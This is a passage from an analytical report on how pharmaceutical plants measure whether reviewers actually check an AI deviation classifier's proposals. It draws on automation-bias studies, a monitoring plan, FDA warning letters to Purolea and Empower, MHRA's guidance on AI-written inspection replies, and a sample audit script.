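The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. All the studies were also about visual search, whereas a deviation reviewer mostly reads text and numbers.

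People who review AI output are looking for a rare target, the AI's errors. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment in which just over 200 people looked for a letter T among Ls, helped by boxes supposedly drawn by a model around the targets. The model was right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. When it put a box around an L, people only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. Almost everyone did so when the model was often wrong, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95 per cent of the time. People's overall accuracy still rose as the model became more accurate. When the model missed a T, people were less likely to find it than those who worked without a model.

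A better model can thus make the review both weaker and harder to measure. Suppose an update reduces the deviation classifier's errors from 50 a year to five, and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Reviewers would then sign two wrong classes a year instead of five, so the update is an improvement. But the plant would need 12 years to see 60 natural AI errors, up from a little over a year. During that time, it may continue to describe its reviewers as a strong safeguard even though they no longer are.

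Incentives could make this worse. Yin and colleagues prove, in a mathematical model of self-interested workers, that as AI errors become rarer, rewards based only on accuracy have to grow without limit to sustain a given level of effort. A worker who accepts everything from a nearly perfect AI earns almost as much as one who checks. They propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI errs. Quality reviewers also have legal duties and professional pride, so the result may overstate the problem in a drug plant. But a reviewer measured on the number of deviations closed has a similar reason to skim.

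Planting errors also changes the behaviour the firm wants to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter, and adding extra trials with known targets helped the students find more of the real ones. In a second experiment, the students searched for two letters. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Likewise, a firm that plants only errors about rooms may train its reviewers to check rooms without learning whether they notice a wrong batch number.

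The mix of cases also affects how people perform in real work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people who looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. One image in three was a known case with feedback. The rest represented unlabelled work, and 20 per cent of the cells in them were cancerous. When the share of cancerous cells among the known cases was 50 per cent instead of 20, people missed fewer in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. A test in which 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors caught by reviewers who normally see one wrong proposal in 200.

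Adding a second reader may not prevent missed errors, because both readers tend to miss errors that are rare. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, and individual students missed about half of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. Errors are also rare among the routine deviations that blind re-reviewers check, which is another reason to draw more of the sample from areas where errors are likely.

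### Accepting reliance and validating the model or the team

A firm could also stop treating the reviewer as a safeguard, record that the decision relies on the AI, and validate the classifier as if nobody checked its output. This makes measurement much easier, because the firm can test the model on every past deviation with an established class, but can test the reviewer only on the AI's errors. If the model classifies 300 past deviation reports without error, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 per cent.

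The drawback is that this error rate has to be very low. Lijo calculates that checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85 per cent if someone needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model is that good takes 352 error-free drafts. If a wrongly closed deviation leads to 100 hours of later work, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.08 per cent, which would take roughly 3,600 error-free reports to show. The formula leaves out harm to patients, which would lower the threshold further.

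The firm also has to keep auditing the model, because nobody downstream will notice if it drifts. Draft Annex 22 would still rule out a language model for this task. A firm in the United States would still pay for the human review that an FDA official has called for, but would not count that review as evidence.

Validating the person and the model as a team falls between these positions. According to BioPharm International, such a test should cover whether qualified users recognise the tool's limitations, detect its errors, document their decisions and escalate exceptions under a realistic workload. In the simplest version, reviewers classify deviations with established classes, with and without the AI, and the test compares their final error rates. Amin's pilot did roughly this. Agreement with the quality department's consensus rose from 82 per cent without the AI to 90 per cent with it,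 and serious misclassifications fell by 24 per cent.

A plant needs this result before it adopts a tool, but it does not measure reliance. Amin does not report how often reviewers corrected the classifier when it was wrong, and a team can score 90 per cent because the reviewers are careful or because the model is good. If the score depends on the model, the result no longer holds once the model gets worse. If a supplier hosts and updates the model, the firm might have to repeat the test several times a year.

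### A monitoring plan for the sterile plant

Suppose the plant has six reviewers and 1,000 deviations a year, and requires the reviewer to open named records and enter a class before seeing the AI's proposal. It could monitor the review as follows.

| Check | How often | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Records opened before signing | Every deviation | The reviewer did not open the pressure log or the room register |
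| Overrides by class, room and reviewer, with a panel settling each one | Monthly | A shift after a change to the model or screen, or a correct proposal changed to a lower class |
| Blind re-review of 20 deviations signed "minor" in rooms where the product is exposed | Monthly | Any wrong class that the panel confirms |
| Test on 25 old reports per reviewer in a copy of the system, with two or three wrong proposals each | Twice a year, and before a new model version goes live | Any missed error that would have hidden a major or critical deviation, or too many correct proposals changed |

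Because reviewers enter their own class first, the plant can also measure how often they switch to the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction. The panel should look at every switch from "major" to "minor".

The re-review covers 240 deviations a year. If the panel finds no wrong class among them, at most about 1.2 per cent of the "minor" classes in those rooms are wrong. The tests contain about 30 planted errors a year. If reviewers catch them all, the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5 per cent after one year and 4.9 per cent after two, provided the model and the procedure have not changed. Some planted errors should depend on a fact missing from the operator's report, such as what the room is for, and the mix should change between tests.

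If a check confirms that a deviation was given the wrong class, the plant should re-examine similar deviations since the last clean check, including any whose batches it has already released. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the plant should ask them what they looked at, because the cause may be a slow link to the pressure log rather than carelessness.

The plan adds about 540 reviews a year to the original 1,000, not counting the panel's time. Some plants will find that too much work, and a plant with 100 deviations a year would wait far too long to get meaningful numbers from its live work. Such plants should record that their decisions rely on the AI and test the classifier as though nobody reviewed its proposals.

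## What inspectors and auditors treat as evidence of reliance

An inspector usually has a few days on site and no figures on how many wrong AI outputs the reviewers sign, so they have to judge from other evidence whether anyone checked. In one case from 2026, a firm told FDA's investigators that it had depended on AI. In another, the UK regulator MHRA received documents with mistakes that a competent reviewer would have caught. In a third case, which concerned prescriptions and did not involve AI, FDA compared many records and inferred that nobody had exercised individual judgement. The same method would also work on AI-assisted records.

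### The Purolea letter

FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, in October 2025. The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA wrote in its warning letter of 2 April 2026 that a firm that drafts documents with AI must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with GMP. Purolea had not done this, and FDA called the failure a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

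FDA did not name an error in any of these documents. The violation was the missing review, so Purolea could not have answered it by showing that the drafts were correct.

The investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product that meets its specification. Purolea replied that it had not known about this legal requirement because its AI agent "never told" it. FDA presented this as overreliance on AI. Because the agent's failure was an omission, a line-by-line review of the documents it wrote might not have exposed it, but someone who knew the regulations would have seen that a step was missing. The law firm AGG concludes in *Won't Get Fooled Again* that companies cannot rely on AI agents to identify the rules that apply to them.

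Only a few paragraphs of the letter are about AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outside. Purolea released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and it accepted its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also considered two products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, to be unapproved new drugs.

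A quality unit that releases batches without reviewing their records would probably have neglected its procedures no matter who wrote them. The case therefore shows how FDA treats a firm with almost no review. It is weaker evidence of how the agency would treat the sterile plant, where a qualified person signs every deviation class.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from the agent. FDA said the resulting documents must be accurate and compliant, but did not specify how long a review should take, which records the reviewer should open or whether checking a sample would be enough.

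### How much review is enough

Before the letter arrived, speakers at a legal conference in December 2025 had asked how FDA would regulate AI that helps to develop or make a product without being part of it (Eglovitch 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*). *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that the trade association PhRMA had asked a narrower question about FDA's draft guidance on credibility: how a human in the loop affects the risk assessment.

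Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that earlier AI warning letters dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, so they gave no guidance on reliance. The Purolea letter was about how a manufacturer used AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not take the letter to mean that the agency opposes AI.

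Michael Davis, the acting head of FDA's drug centre, then extended the demand for clearance from one firm to the whole industry. In the same remarks, which National Law Review quotes, he called AI a "legitimate aid".

Later accounts have changed FDA's description of this reviewer. FDA's letter requires an "authorized" person, but Davis has "expert" and *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, from the private consultancy The FDA Group, has "qualified". A firm can authorise somebody who does not know enough to find the mistake. US rules require qualified staff anyway, so the difference may be small in practice, but a firm that writes its procedure from a consultant's summary may not notice that the regulator's word was "authorized".

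The lawyers at Epstein Becker Green asked in that article whether proven reliability could justify less review. They focus on the word "any" because the time AI saves depends on how much checking remains. There is a good case for a sliding standard, because reviewers who read everything with equal care will have less time for the outputs that matter.

A firm can show that an AI tool is reliable only for the errors it tested for. Purolea's agent might have scored well on a test of the procedures it wrote and still never have mentioned process validation. FDA's wording also leaves the risk with the firm. If a plant checks one in five AI-drafted procedures and an unchecked one contains a mistake, that document was not accurate, and the tool's good record may be a weak defence.

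Epstein Becker Green also considers whether FDA might assess such tools itself. FDA has rarely done this, the most notable case being a reagent it licensed as a product, which manufacturers use to test for bacterial toxins. The firm thinks a voluntary programme is more likely, similar to the one FDA uses to qualify drug development tools. This could spare each manufacturer from validating the same software, but it would not settle how carefully reviewers at a particular plant read the output. The firm also warns software suppliers that a customer cited by FDA might sue them for overstating what their product can do.

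### How rarely AI appears in enforcement

There are few other published enforcement cases. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the Purolea letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) describes a search for "Artificial Intelligence" in FDA's warning letters and in a database that also covers inspection reports. The search found five documents. In each, AI was one of eight or nine observations and appeared alongside more serious and better-established violations, such as inadequate microbiological testing or the marketing of an unapproved device.

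The Purolea letter was the first in which FDA's drug centre identified AI as a contributing factor when it found a finished medicine adulterated, the legal term for a drug made in breach of GMP. The consultancy Axendia (2026) called the letter a defining moment, but Global Key Solutions concludes that observations about AI remain a small part of what FDA cites.

Firms may rely on AI more often than the low count suggests. A keyword search finds a letter only if FDA's staff learned about the AI and chose to mention it. Purolea volunteered the information. If it had not, FDA might have cited the same unreviewed procedures without mentioning AI. FDA also issues warning letters after only some inspections.

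### Mistakes that a proper review would have caught

MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026), a post of 29 June on the inspectors' blog, describes poor verification in more detail, but in a narrower setting. It covers the use of AI in the written replies that firms send to the regulator after a GxP inspection to explain how they will correct the deficiencies.

One reply ran to more than 90 pages and did not address the deficiencies the inspectors had found. In another case, a firm used AI to reply to a serious deficiency that affected patient safety. The reply contained inaccurate information and cited nonexistent references. Staff from several disciplines had to check it against all relevant MHRA guidance, so a review that would normally take about four hours took more than 20. The errors also delayed the correction of serious compliance failures.

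MHRA lists six warning signs of inadequate verification. Some are more informative than others, and the last column of the table gives this report's assessment of their weight, not MHRA's.

| Warning sign | What it suggests about the review |
|---|---|
| False statements or references that do not exist | Strong evidence that nobody checked that item, since looking up the reference would have exposed it |
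| Little detail about the organisation where an inspector would expect it | Fairly strong, if the missing facts were in the firm's own records |
| Generic language that does not fit the circumstances | Moderate, because people also copy from templates |
| Regulations cited without saying why they are relevant | Moderate, because the writer may know the reason and leave it out |
| Terminology that changes between submissions | Weak, because different authors use different words |
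| Long answers that miss the subject | Weak on checking, though the reviewer evidently did not ask whether the text answered the question |

Inspectors do not need to establish that AI wrote the text, which is difficult, because MHRA treats these patterns as weaknesses of the quality system whatever caused them. A false reference shows that a check failed, but an accurate reply is not evidence of checking, because it could come from a careful reviewer or from a good model whose output nobody read.

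MHRA expects every reply to be accurate, verifiable and suited to its regulatory context, with evidence for its factual claims. It also expects suitably experienced people to review the reply and someone with authority to sign it. Like FDA's letter, these expectations cover who reviews the reply and what the result should be, but leave the method to the firm.

If a reply falls short, MHRA may reject it or send it back. It may also give the firm higher priority for future inspections, examine how the firm verifies documents, or refer the firm to the Inspection Action Group, which handles serious cases. A firm may choose to disclose its use of AI by stating which sections involved it and confirming that a person verified and approved them. Inspectors will count this in the firm's favour, which gives firms a reason to be open, but the confirmation of human review has the same limits as any other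 signature.

The same kind of evidence can appear in the sterile plant's deviation records. If a signed rationale cites a procedure the plant has never had, or places a filling-room event in the washing area, the reviewer did not check that statement. An inspector can find such errors by comparing the rationale with the plant's documents. The incorrect "minor" classification of the six-minute pressure drop is harder to find this way, because every statement in its rationale is true.

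### Identical statements and missing judgement

In a warning letter of 18 September 2026 to Empower Pharmacy in Houston, FDA inferred from patterns across records that, in many cases, professionals had not exercised the individual judgement the law required. This makes the letter a useful analogy, although it is not a finding about AI.

Empower is a compounding pharmacy, which prepares medicines for individual patients. US law exempts such pharmacies from drug approval and GMP requirements under certain conditions, including that they do not regularly, or in inordinate amounts, make what is essentially a copy of a drug already on the market. A modified product does not count as a copy if the prescriber determines that the change makes a significant difference for an identified patient. Empower made versions of the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide with an added vitamin.

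Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter To Empower Pharmacy* describes three kinds of record that FDA's investigators collected. Some prescriptions contained no statement of a significant difference. Others contained statements repeated word for word across many patients, which FDA thought might have been prepared in advance for prescribers to select. Production records showed a large volume (redacted in the public version), which led FDA to suggest that the stated differences were "pretextual".

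Mintz's *FDA in Flux* reports that FDA also criticised software platforms that offer prescribers a menu of ready-made statements, saying they call into question whether the prescriber made an individual determination. A deviation classifier that supplies a finished rationale for the reviewer to accept raises a similar doubt.

The inference has limits even in its own field. FDA has not banned standard forms, and it states in its guidance that it does not generally intend to question a determination that the prescriber has documented. No court has ruled on the allegations in the letter, and Empower told CBS News that it had already remedied many of the issues (*Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*). Many patients can also have the same medical reason for the same change, and identical wording would then be accurate.

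When the same deviation recurs, such as a balance drifting out of tolerance six times, six identical rationales may all be right. Identical wording is more suspicious when the facts differ, for example when records from a corridor, a washing area and a filling room all contain the same paragraph about a "brief, self-correcting" pressure drop. Inspectors can also compare the number of deviations a reviewer signs with the time taken. A reviewer who signs forty in two hours has an average of three minutes for each, which may be too little to open the logs.

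Language models make wording weaker evidence of reliance, because they can phrase the same unexamined judgement differently every time. FDA might have had more trouble questioning Empower's prescriptions if software had written a new paragraph for each patient. Mondaq makes the related point that replacing a checkbox with a free-text field does not by itself supply the missing assessment. A plant that requires reviewers to type a reason should therefore ask for a fact missing from the AI's rationale, such as the lowest reading in the pressure log.

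### An audit of the deviation classifier

Suppose a company that has its medicine filled at the sterile plant sends an auditor. The company has good reason to ask about the AI, since FDA reminded Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. According to the plant's written description of the system, reviewers verify each proposed class, so the AI has only a supporting influence. The auditor wants to know whether that is true. No regulator appears to have published a script for such an audit, so the one below is reconstructed from the rules and cases already described.

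The auditor first requests the documents in this table. Its last column separates what regulators require or have proposed from what is only good practice.

| Document | What the auditor looks for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System list and the classifier's intended use | The claim that a person verifies each class | Annex 11 of 2011 |
| Procedure for classing deviations | The records that a reviewer must open before signing | § 211.22 requires written procedures that staff follow; naming the records is good practice |
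| Validation file, with the raw test results | Tests on reports that identify a room only by number | § 211.68 and Annex 11 for the system's performance; the choice of tests is the auditor's |
| Audit trail of sampled deviations | The proposed class, the signed class, and the reason for any change | Annex 11 and MHRA's data integrity guidance; keeping the AI's original proposal is good practice |
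| Log of the records each reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer saw the pressure log before signing | Good practice; § 211.68 and Annex 11 do not ask for a log of what people read |
| Training records and results of reviewer tests | Evidence that reviewers correct wrong proposals | Existing rules for training; draft Annex 22 for monitoring performance |

Law firms and consultants mostly recommend more documentation. Dechert advises companies to document human oversight of AI outputs as best practice. That is sensible, but an oversight policy is evidence of what the firm intended, so the auditor should ask for the underlying records as well as the summaries. In Empower's case, FDA found discrepancies in vial counts and unexplained entries in the paperwork the pharmacy had submitted to support its corrections.

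Next, the auditor picks 20 deviations signed off as "minor" in rooms where the product is exposed. This sample is too small to find wrong classifications reliably. If 1 per cent were wrong, 20 records would include at least one only about 18 per cent of the time. Reviewers' habits are easier to find because they leave traces in more records. If reviewers skipped the pressure log in one case out of ten, the sample would include at least one such case about 88 per cent of the time.

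For each of the 20 records, the auditor works out the class from the pressure log and the room register before looking at what the AI proposed and what the reviewer signed. One record covers the six-minute pressure drop. The register shows that the room is used for filling, so the class should have been "major". The reviewer signed "minor" after 50 seconds without opening the log or the register.

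The auditor then talks to the reviewer, with the AI's rationale hidden from view.

| Question | Points to supporting influence | Points to indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| Which records did you open before signing this one? | "The pressure log and the room register", and the access log agrees | "The summary already gave the duration" |
| Why is it minor and not major? | Reasons from the room, the process step and the readings | The AI's reasons, in much the same words |
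| When did you last change a proposal, and why? | A specific case and the record that settled it | "I can't remember one" |
| What does the tool tend to get wrong? | "It can't tell what a room is for from its number" | "It's validated" |
| What do you do when the system is down? | "I class them from the file, which takes longer" | "They wait until it's back" |
| How many do you sign on a busy day? | A number that leaves time to open the records | A number that does not |

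No single answer establishes whether a reviewer relied on the model. A reviewer may be unable to remember an override because the model is very good, and deviations may wait during an outage because the plant's procedure requires it. The question about the class needs the most care, because a capable reviewer who signed without looking can work out a good reason on the spot. That demonstrates ability but doesn't establish what the reviewer did at the time. The auditor should therefore give more weight to logs made at the time than to later explanations. If the reviewer claims to have checked the pressure log on paper, the auditor can ask to see the printout.

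In this case, the reviewer looks up the room, sees that it is the filling room and says at once that the event was "major". The reviewer knew how to do the check but did not do it. If most of the other 19 records also show no sign that anyone opened the logs, the auditor should conclude that the AI's influence is indirect and that the plant's description of the system is wrong. If the other 19 show careful checks, the auditor has found one lapse, perhaps with a local cause such as a rushed shift.

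If an FDA investigator found the same record, the more natural citation would be § 211.192, because nobody thoroughly investigated an unexplained discrepancy before the batch left the plant. Section 211.22(c), the paragraph FDA used against Purolea, would not fit well because it deals with procedures and specifications. The investigator would probably not cite reliance itself, though reliance on the AI would explain why nobody investigated thoroughly. Davis has said that FDA will treat over-reliance as a violation in its own right, but Purolea, the firm that FDA cited for it, had done no real review.

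The customer's auditor has more freedom and can ask for changes that no regulation specifies. The plant should reopen the pressure-drop deviation and re-examine other events in that room that reviewers signed as "minor". It can then either make reviewers open the logs or correct the description to say that the decision relies on the AI. If it corrects the description, the auditor has little reason to ask reviewers how they check each class and should spend the time on the classifier's test results.
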